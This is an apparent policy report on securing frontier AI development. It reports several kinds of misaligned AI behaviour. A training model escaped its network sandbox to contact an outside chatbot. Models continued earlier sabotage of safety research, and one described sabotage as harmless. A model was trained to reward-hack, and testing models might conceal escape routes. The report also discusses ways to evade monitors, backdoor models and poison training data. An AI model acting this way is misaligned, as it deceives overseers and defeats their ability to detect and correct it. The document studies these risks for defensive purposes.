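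Requiring several people to approve a sensitive action works only if they check it separately. Suppose each of two reviewers, working alone, would wrongly approve 20% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of harmful requests get through. If the second reviewer signs whatever the first has signed, 20% get through. If each assumes that the other has checked, every harmful request gets through with two signatures.

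### Why a broken monitor can be worse than none

If a company's monitor is broken, the company may take the lack of alerts as good news and relax its other protections. With no monitor at all, it would know that it couldn't see what its model was doing, and would probably limit the model's access.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is misbehaving, and has a monitor that would detect this 90% of the time and never raises false alarms. After a month without alerts, the chance of misbehaviour should fall to:

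(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%

If the monitor stopped working on the first day, the month without alerts provides no evidence and the chance is still 10%. The company now believes the risk is about a ninth of its true level. It might therefore give the model access to more systems, which it wouldn't have done without a monitor.

An alert that staff ignore can also falsely reassure everyone else. Colleagues who know that a monitor exists but never see its alerts tend to assume that somebody would tell them about a problem, and the people writing a safety case may assume the same.

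A neglected monitor's records can still help investigators after an incident, and the monitor does little harm if nobody has relaxed other precautions because of it. The danger grows with the number of decisions that depend on it. Developers can reduce the danger by regularly feeding the monitor a harmless test event and checking that the alert reaches someone who can act. The test also has to cover the response to the alert, as an incident at OpenAI in September showed.

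### The September pause and the 35-second halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone had to stop the job by hand about two and a half hours later. Because the alert worked, a test of the monitor alone would have passed without revealing the problem with the shutdown.

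OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, and planned a new training run with improvements to alignment.

In November, OpenAI described a new halt system in *Control Room*. The system connects to every research job that asks a model for output, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identity. The next time the job asks the model for output, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

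The block works on the servers that run the model, so it applies even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it covers until it works again. An attacker who disabled it would therefore stop OpenAI's frontier research instead of freeing the models from control.

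This default puts integrity ahead of availability, so anyone who can disable Control Room can halt a great deal of expensive work, and a few false stops could tempt staff to look for ways around it. The default wouldn't help if an attacker could make the system approve a job it should block. Because Control Room works by cutting off a model's output, it presumably also wouldn't stop programs that an agent had already started, or a copy of the model running somewhere else.

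The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop. In September, detection took up to 15 minutes, so a faster halt would have removed most of the delay. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. If the automatic stop works, faster detection would now help more than shortening the 35-second halt.

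### Offline training and staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's wider changes. Frontier training now has no live internet access. 日本時事新聞 describes three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

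OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate. Agents had used a hidden channel between isolated tasks in the Hugging Face incident. Models can try far more routes than a human team could, but a misaligned model could deliberately leave one out of its report so that the route stays open. A developer that relies on such tests needs to check the testing models, for example by using several different models and having people plant known flaws for them to find.

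OpenAI says it controls research so tightly because the models haven't finished their safety training and take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. Researchers also run more of them together than customers do. For instance, the company used 10,000 agents in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

As a model moves towards release, OpenAI relies on different safeguards.

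| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous use, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Before each move, the company reviews the model and the safeguards. An internal safety group may examine the decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

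Alignment assurance matters most when a model moves from research to internal deployment. During research, OpenAI isolates its models because it accepts that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI then depends much more on evidence that the model is aligned. If someone had falsified that evidence, the review could give a misaligned model access to systems that staff use to supervise it.

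On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aim and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

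A safety case would be most useful if it made the company defend claims about how its tools work together. Before 20 September, OpenAI had a monitor, on-call staff and an automatic shutdown, but a claim that together these would quickly stop a model that reached the internet would have been false.

Stronger security can also delay the evidence. When OpenAI tightened its research environments after the July incident, many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to the new systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense if the results will decide whether other training can resume.

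### When training spoils the monitor's evidence

An oversight tool can also lose its value even if nobody attacks it and it has no faults. For example, monitors often read a model's written chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this could be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers, but notes that researchers worry changes in training could make the reasoning less informative.

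One such change is rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and mentions the cheating in its reasoning 90% of the time. A monitor that catches every mention flags 9% of tasks. If training then penalises reasoning about cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating, or only to stop mentioning it. If it still cheats on 10% of tasks but mentions it 20% of the time, the monitor flags 2%, which would look to the developer like a large improvement in behaviour.

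OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models in this way, though not that of GPT-5.5. Its May 2026 study of the effects, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough of this training would do damage, and its policy is still to avoid it.

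Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. Some doubt seems reasonable, because a test of monitorability can cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that testers know how to provoke.

Anthropic has made this mistake more than once. Before it discovered the error that exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought, it had found one that affected far fewer training episodes, in Opus 4.6. Redwood Research also lists a miscommunication involving Opus 4, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the Opus 4.6 error. Two companies with a policy against grading reasoning have done it by accident, so the policy needs an automatic check. A log of exactly what the reward function received would also show which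 episodes an error had affected.

### Would models sabotage safety research?

AI models now help produce safety evidence, so a model that sabotaged this work could damage the evidence about itself or its successors. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in April 2026, reports tests of four Claude models for this behaviour, two of them pre-release versions (Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7).

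AISI built 297 scenarios in which the model worked alone as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, its methods and whether the research threatened the model's continued operation. AI graders checked the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed the graders' work.

AISI also ran a continuation test. It had another model write realistic sabotage attempts, cut them off at various points, and presented them to the tested model as that model's own earlier work. The tested model could correct the problem, report it or continue the sabotage.

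| Model | Sabotage without prompting | Actively continued earlier sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

The graders flagged some cases in the unprompted test, but people who checked those cases found that the graders had made mistakes. The two newest models rarely refused to help with safety research, whereas models in earlier rounds often refused.

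These results are encouraging but can't rule out a low rate of sabotage. If each scenario ran once and the set was representative of real work, zero cases in 297 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, by the usual rule of thumb (3 ÷ 297). At that rate, a company that gave a model 10,000 research tasks could see about 100 acts of sabotage. The results may also not reflect real use, because all four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, and may have behaved differently because they recognised a test.

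It is hard to know how much weight to give the continuation test. A model in ordinary use may never find sabotage in its own history, although it could if it took over another model's work on a shared project. AISI doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it.

Most worryingly, when the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on with it, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A supervisor who read only Mythos Preview's reports would miss most of these cases, while one who also read its reasoning would have a much better chance of catching them. AISI is uncertain about the cause. Anthropic's accidental grading is a possible cause, but it can't easily explain such a large difference because the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet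 4.6.

### What outside checks add

A developer has commercial reasons to interpret its own records generously, and outsiders can't see most of those records. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based largely on how much an auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and look at the company as a whole.

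At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so today's auditors can't fully rule out that a company edited its logs before handing them over. Tamper-evident logs could make such edits easier to detect if someone outside the company held copies of the logs' fingerprints.

Audit findings can also go out of date within days. Under the paper's proposal, each finding would include the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when they change. For example, a finding that monitors cover every training run would need to be rechecked when the company opened a new cluster.

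Auditors can judge an oversight tool best by watching it in use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees, usually on site. Most outside evaluators have tested models only through an external interface, where they can't see whether alerts reach anyone or whether staff respond. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have tested the automatic shutdown before 20 September.

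METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. It carried out the second at OpenAI after the July incident. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data, so they depended on what OpenAI gave them. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

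Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to be continuous and to cover monitoring, internal agents' permissions and model alignment. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to its board or a similar body. Evaluators on site may come across research secrets unrelated to their work. Supervision, staff vetting and limits on what they can take away would reduce that risk, but would also make evaluators less independent if the company applied them too strictly.

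Auditors can check only what the records allow them to reconstruct, however much access they get. In July 2026, Solozobov proposed measuring this by checking whether the saved evidence shows, among other things, what an agent did, what it was allowed to do, what the monitor could see and who was responsible. An early version of the scoring tool checks twelve fields and gives a score from 0 to 1.

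Solozobov scored four existing sets of records that looked equally good. Their scores ranged from 0.458 (5.5 of the twelve fields) to 0.833 (10 fields). None kept enough information for an investigator to rerun a decision under changed conditions, such as different permissions or a monitor hidden from the agent. In an artificial example of a release check, the original record scored 0.542 and failed, while a version with better logging scored 0.667 and passed.

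This is a small demonstration by one researcher, using data from only one real evaluation system and some generic records, so the scores don't show how well frontier developers keep their evidence. The measure is most useful before an evaluation starts, when a developer can still add missing fields. It covers only whether the evidence is sufficient, so a complete set of false records could score as well as a true one.

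## What company policies and governments put first

Most frontier developers publish a safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These policies are some of the best public evidence of what companies protect first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them on nine common elements. Eleven policies cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. None of the nine elements is the protection of training data, test systems or oversight tools.

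### The threshold rule

Under most of these policies, the company strengthens its protection when a model reaches a stated level of capability. For example, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a tougher version of RAND's level 2, called 2+, once a model could help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends the same level for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale. Level 3 applies once a model has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates, and level 4 once a model could replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at about the same cost.

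Companies wait for these thresholds because strong security is expensive and slows research. Google DeepMind, for example, accepts that states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but thinks automated defences would limit the harm enough that higher security would not justify slowing innovation. It also argues that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled at stealing weights. That argument is weaker if a more capable group steals the weights and sells or publishes them.

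In criticality analysis terms, the threshold rule ranks models rather than assets. It helps a company decide when its weights need more protection, but not whether to protect the weights or its test results first.

The rule also makes security depend on evaluations. If someone falsifies a test so that a dangerous model appears harmless, the company has no reason to strengthen the model's protection, and the weights stay easier to steal. Companies allow for uncertainty. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches the actual threshold. Neither precaution helps much if the company is confident in a false result.

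### Three current policies compared

OpenAI's security commitments are in two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes the company's security measures and how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the thresholds at which the company must add safeguards. The table compares both with Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

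| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | May 2026 and 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main assets | Weights | Weights, training data, customer data | Weights |
| What triggers more protection | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons, AI that could sabotage important work, automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement | Ability in weapons, cyber, manipulation or AI research |
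| Attackers | Opportunistic thieves first, then well-resourced groups and states | Outsiders and insiders, with no grade | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups first, then states |
| Highest RAND level | Roughly level 4, recommended for the industry | None named | Level 4, recommended for the whole field |
| Tampering | Changes to weights, and training that departs from published principles | Integrity as a general aim | Changes to weights, and signs of tampering in training data |
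| Evaluation systems | Possible manipulation of safety evidence by AI | No specific protection | No specific protection |
| Oversight tools | Central logs of AI development, which AI checks for threats | Logs and monitoring of access to weights | Monitoring, and an assessment of whether safeguards could be disabled |

All three companies give the most detail about protecting weights. OpenAI calls training data a critical asset, but its list of example measures has two entries about access to weights and none about preventing data poisoning. For weights, it lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs. Google DeepMind says only that level 2+ may include reviewing training data for tampering.

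Anthropic pays the most attention to the evidence that a model is safe. It expects misaligned AI to become a concern first inside AI companies, where models could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their safety. Anthropic recommends that, if AI comes to do most of the research, analysts consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence. It also wants controls on everyone at the company, including the chief executive.

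Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the company's principles. This could reveal tampering as well as theft. But the policy doesn't explain how Anthropic would protect the logs or the AI that reads them. The policy's strictest standards for evidence also apply only at the threshold for automated research, although models already help produce safety evidence.

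That threshold is hard to measure. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if models would normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI for research without reaching this version of the threshold. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost.

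### Insiders and rivals

The companies disagree about insiders. Google DeepMind designed level 2+ partly to deal with them. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and those working for a state, from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard, which it still uses as a baseline. It argued that a weapons disaster would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a general way around the safeguards was a more likely cause than theft. This argument, like Google DeepMind's about capable thieves, is less convincing if a thief publishes the weights.

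Anthropic argued that the main danger in automated research was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally wouldn't involve stealing weights. If that is right, monitors, logs and reliable tests should rank higher than they do in most policies.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend stronger security for the whole industry than they commit to on their own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from what it thinks every developer should do. For models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Google DeepMind can accept security below its recommended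 level if it matches the security of similar models elsewhere.

There is a reasonable argument for this when the danger is theft. If five companies have equally dangerous models and one is poorly protected, a thief can steal that one, so extra security at the other four achieves less. The argument is weaker for tampering. If an attacker plants a backdoor in Google's model, Google's customers are at risk and the model's test results are misleading, however badly Google's rivals protect their own models.

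### When a model crossed the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model with "High" ability to have security controls during development and safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical," the highest threshold, needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it.

OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

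*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. By August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The threshold still gave OpenAI a public reason for its August training pause. But a company that waits for a threshold before choosing its safeguards may have to build them when a dangerous model already exists, and some level 5 measures take years.

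### How specific the promises are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the policies on each criterion. That company would score 54% overall.

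| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including security | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. In governance, for example, Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero.

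The criteria for treating risks include containment, which Stelling and colleagues define as information security that stops people from stealing a model and stops the model from copying itself to outside systems. Even in this detailed study, containment mainly means confidentiality, so a company would get little credit under that definition for protecting its test results very well.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair a measurable level of risk with a measurable level of protection. For instance, a company might promise to stop training a model once it can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, unless outside testers with a $1 million budget have tried and failed to reach the weights. Anyone who saw the test results could check whether the company had kept its promise.

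Few current promises are that clear. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Naming a RAND level is more informative than promising "appropriate" security, but it can still be interpreted in different ways. Google DeepMind, for example, follows the goals of RAND's levels but doesn't commit to the specific measures.

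Low scores don't necessarily mean weak security, because Stelling and colleagues judged whether companies had written down certain commitments, not how good those commitments were or whether companies kept them. All three companies have published new documents since the study, so the scores don't apply directly to the versions compared here.

### What security specialists would fund

Gekker and colleagues asked what the whole field should do, including governments and companies that don't build frontier models. They interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, then refined the ideas at a workshop. More than 20 experts contributed. Participants ranked the proposals separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and specialists then wrote a detailed plan for each priority.

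| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI | A shared collection of security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for the most demanding security tests |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
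| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI might attack the systems that host it |
| 6 | Partnerships between governments and companies | Sharing information about threats and incidents |

The other four priorities in the top ten are security audits, tamper-proof hardware for weights, mathematical proofs of security properties, and risk management for AI agents. Two of the ten concern the behavior of AI agents, which suggests that specialists are worried about more than theft. But none of the ten is mainly about poisoned training data or the integrity of test results.

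The two rankings, by importance and by cost-effectiveness, differ considerably. A national deterrence strategy could matter enormously, but only a government could create one, while a collection of security advice is cheap and almost anyone could start it. Only information sharing and risk management for agents are among both the ten most important priorities and the six most cost-effective.

The rankings also depend on who took part and how the researchers organised the exercise. Staff from Irregular, which sells the kind of security testing that ranked second for cost-effectiveness, helped design the interviews and workshop. RAND told the peer reviewers about this and asked them to check whether the method favoured anyone's commercial interests. That check helps, but reviewers can't know how a different group would have voted.

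### Published promises and actual practice

A company may protect assets that its policy never mentions. Besides its main policy, Anthropic has a web page listing security measures it planned in October 2024, many of which were already in place (Anthropic, 2026). They include sweeps for hidden recording devices, fake model weights to attract intruders, and restrictions on access to training techniques. Someone who read only the main policy might underestimate how much Anthropic was doing to protect its research secrets.

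Companies also have security reasons to keep some measures private, so their policies are better evidence of what they will promise than of how they divide their security budgets. The policies may emphasize weights so much partly because RAND's security levels, which don't cover tampering, gave companies a standard to cite for protecting weights.

Published promises can also make a company look safer than it is. In its May framework, OpenAI said it ran models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. This may have been accurate, but agents in training reached the internet indirectly that same month, so readers could easily have overestimated how well the models were contained.

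Even information about risk can be too sensitive to share widely inside a company. Anthropic used to give its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has promised only that at least 200 employees will receive them. This protects secrets better, but fewer people can notice a mistake in the evidence.

### Laws and the White House Accord

Governments are starting to give company policies legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because precise ones are easier to break. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice, by contrast, are asked to define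 measurable levels of risk.

The White House has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord isn't limited to systems smarter than people.

On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for carrying out the accord, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

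These deadlines cover who will check the companies, but not which assets to protect first. The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first contracts may need to change once it is clear what auditors should look for. If the standards cover only access to weights, a company could pass its audit even if any administrator could edit its test results. Standards that also covered changes to training data, evaluations and logs would let auditors check measures that companies don't describe in public.

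## Which compromises would most undermine alignment assurance

Until the White House standards arrive, developers have to decide for themselves which compromises would be worst. Researchers have made four main arguments, each for putting a different thing first: model weights, protection against tampering, the systems that produce safety evidence, or the models that companies use internally. Only the argument about internal models began as an explicit proposal to protect one thing before others. The other three began as a choice of research topic, a complaint about neglect and a set of warnings, so turning any of them into a ranking takes an extra step.

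### Weights first

The argument for protecting weights first is that nobody can take back a stolen copy, a thief can run it without the developer's safeguards, and weights are easier to defend than the developer's other assets. If all three premises are true, a developer gets a lot of protection for its money by starting with weights.

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says his team decided to "at least start" with weights in its 2024 RAND study because so many expensive inputs go into them. RAND acknowledged that integrity, availability and other assets matter, but left them out of the study. Neither Nevo nor RAND claims that weights should always come first.

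Stolen weights can't be recalled, but they go out of date. Nevo says this matters when countries are competing for economic advantage, although a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would have been. It matters much less if the defender mainly fears that someone will use the model to do something terrible.

The premise about safeguards is strong for a closed model with dangerous abilities, but it doesn't apply to a model whose weights are already public. RAND saw no value in securing copies of public weights.

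IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size. But it also warns that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, and Nevo describes machine learning infrastructure as "shockingly insecure". How easy an asset is to defend affects how much protection a company can buy for a given sum, but not how much harm losing the asset would do.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the researcher most closely associated with protecting weights first, later proposed a national programme to protect AI from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

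### Integrity first

Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering gets too little attention and can go unnoticed, and that a compromised model can pass its flaws on to later ones. They conclude that companies and governments should invest much more in integrity. Banerjee adds that the best way to preserve integrity is to protect the training data. Banerjee also says that securing weights "isn't enough", but neither work ranks integrity above secrecy in general.

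When a problem is neglected, the first improvements may be easy because few people have worked on it, but neglect doesn't show that the problem is large. Tampering also gets more attention than it used to, in Nevo's later proposal and in parts of some company policies.

There is better evidence that tampering can go unnoticed. Poisoned models have passed ordinary tests in experiments, and the examples used to poison them can look harmless too. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model adopted a broadly misaligned Hitler persona. A filter that judged each example separately would have been unlikely to reject any of them.

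There is a precedent in ordinary software. According to Nevo, a group linked to Russian intelligence put a backdoor into updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them to exploit. They had about 14 months of undetected access.

The more widely a model's backdoor takes effect, the harder it is for an attacker to hide, but that tradeoff might weaken if AI agents talk to one another. If millions of agents ran on the same backdoored model, an agent that received the trigger phrase could pass it to others, much as a computer worm spreads. Banerjee offers this as a quick idea that still needs scrutiny.

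The premise about later models is the least certain, because the experiment in which one model passed a preference for owls to another involved a harmless trait, not a serious flaw.

### Evaluation and oversight first

Published work implies the case for protecting evaluation and oversight systems first, but doesn't make it explicitly. Developers learn how a model behaves through tests, monitors and records, so a developer that can't trust these has no reliable basis for its other beliefs about the model's behaviour, however well it protects everything else.

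Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) come close to making this argument in their Apollo Research report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They describe how companies are handing AI research over to AI agents, and warn of a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned agent influences its successor's training and sabotages the tests that would have revealed the problem. They use this to argue for more transparency, but don't rank evaluation systems above other assets. Another part of the argument comes from Solozobov, who points out that two evaluations can produce the same result even though only one kept enough information to reconstruct what the model did.

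Developers can check some things without these systems. For example, a company can verify a checkpoint's signature or trace a document's origin without testing any model's behaviour. Developers seem to depend on these systems more for checking alignment, because they still judge a model's intentions mainly from what it does and writes.

The tests may also be too weak to be worth much protection. Anthropic researchers trained a misaligned model, Hacker-Opus, by teaching it to cheat for reward. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the model took part in every simulated version of recent incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems without permission. A version not trained to cheat never did. Yet Hacker-Opus's misalignment was very hard to detect with normal behavioural tests, even though nobody had tampered with them.

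An attacker who breaks a test that catches 80% of misaligned models takes away most of the developer's protection, while breaking one that catches only 10% does much less damage. This is a reason to improve tests as well as protect them. It may also be a reason to protect raw records before scores, because investigators can re-examine the records with better methods later.

Anthropic had to go back through old test transcripts in August. Its first search for cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests had missed a set of transcripts. It found them while preparing material for METR and discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. If someone had altered or deleted the January records, the company might never have learned of that incident.

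Accurate records don't guarantee that people will make a good decision. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each person's AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway. Still, it suggests that an AI that prepares evidence for a release decision could influence the outcome without falsifying anything.

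### Internal models first

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that companies should first secure the models they use internally, because the most capable and dangerous models probably operate inside companies, some have fewer safeguards or more access to company systems, and outsiders can barely examine them. Under its proposal for "differential security", an internal model that poses more risk than the company's leading public model would get stronger protection by default, at least enough to withstand OC4 attackers. The essay estimates that companies are now at roughly SL3, one level below that minimum.

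The proposal ranks models, so a company could combine it with any view about which assets matter most. The internal models it covers include "helpful-only" models, which have no built-in safeguards for a thief to remove, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour, as they did with Hacker-Opus. A company may never fully test some of these models because it doesn't plan to release them, and a safety policy that responds only to test results would then miss them.

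Not every internal model is more dangerous than a public one, so the essay recommends that companies list all their internal models and assess the risk of each. Companies might use AI for some of this work, but the essay warns that the AI could collude with the models it assesses.

There is strong evidence that even people inside Anthropic see little of what its internal models do. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. At that rate, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take about two years to review, although the company could presumably work faster in an emergency.

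The evidence that internal models would sabotage anything is weaker. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They reported no research sabotage by Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or a preview version of Opus 4.5, although the models could partly recognise the safety-related scenarios as tests. Later evidence is less reassuring, as some newer models continued sabotage that was already under way, and Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on covert underperformance in safety research.

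Better defences against outsiders would do little about a model that already has access. A company that accepts the case for using models internally therefore has to protect its tests and records from those models, and protect the models from theft.

### The five assets compared

None of the four arguments compares all five assets. The table covers theft of weights and research secrets, and tampering with the other assets or control of them by an intruder.

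| Compromise | Would the developer notice? | Can it undo the damage? | How many models are affected? | Does it falsify evidence or remove a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or research secrets | Perhaps not, because a thief can leave the original unchanged | No, because nobody can recall a copy | One model if the thief takes weights, but secrets can improve many | Removes safeguards from the stolen copy, while evidence about the original still holds |
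| Tampering with training data or checkpoints | Often not, if tests never include the trigger | Only with a clean checkpoint or retraining | The model itself and perhaps its successors | Makes accurate test results misleading |
| Control of a compute cluster | A stoppage is obvious, but altered firmware may not be | Partly, because malicious firmware can survive a wipe | Every model that uses the cluster | Can do both, because tests and logs run there too |
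| Tampering with evaluation infrastructure | Perhaps not, because a false pass looks like a real one | Usually, by repeating the tests, if nobody has yet acted on them | Every model tested since the tampering | Falsifies evidence directly |
| Tampering with oversight tools | Not without regular checks, because a lack of alerts looks like good behaviour | Staff can repair the tool but not recover events it missed | Every model the tool watches | Does both, if people treat a lack of alerts as evidence |

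Most of these compromises can go unnoticed, even theft. SecurityWeek notes that a skilled attacker can copy weights and leave without altering the original file. The compromises differ more in what the developer can undo and what happens to the evidence.

Undoing the damage may involve more than replacing a model. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a backdoored coding agent that writes software across the economy for nine months before anyone finds the backdoor. Companies have to rewrite years of work because they can't tell safe code from unsafe. Testers might well catch such an active backdoor, but recovery is just as hard however the flaw got in. So a false test result could do similar damage if it led a company to release a misaligned agent.

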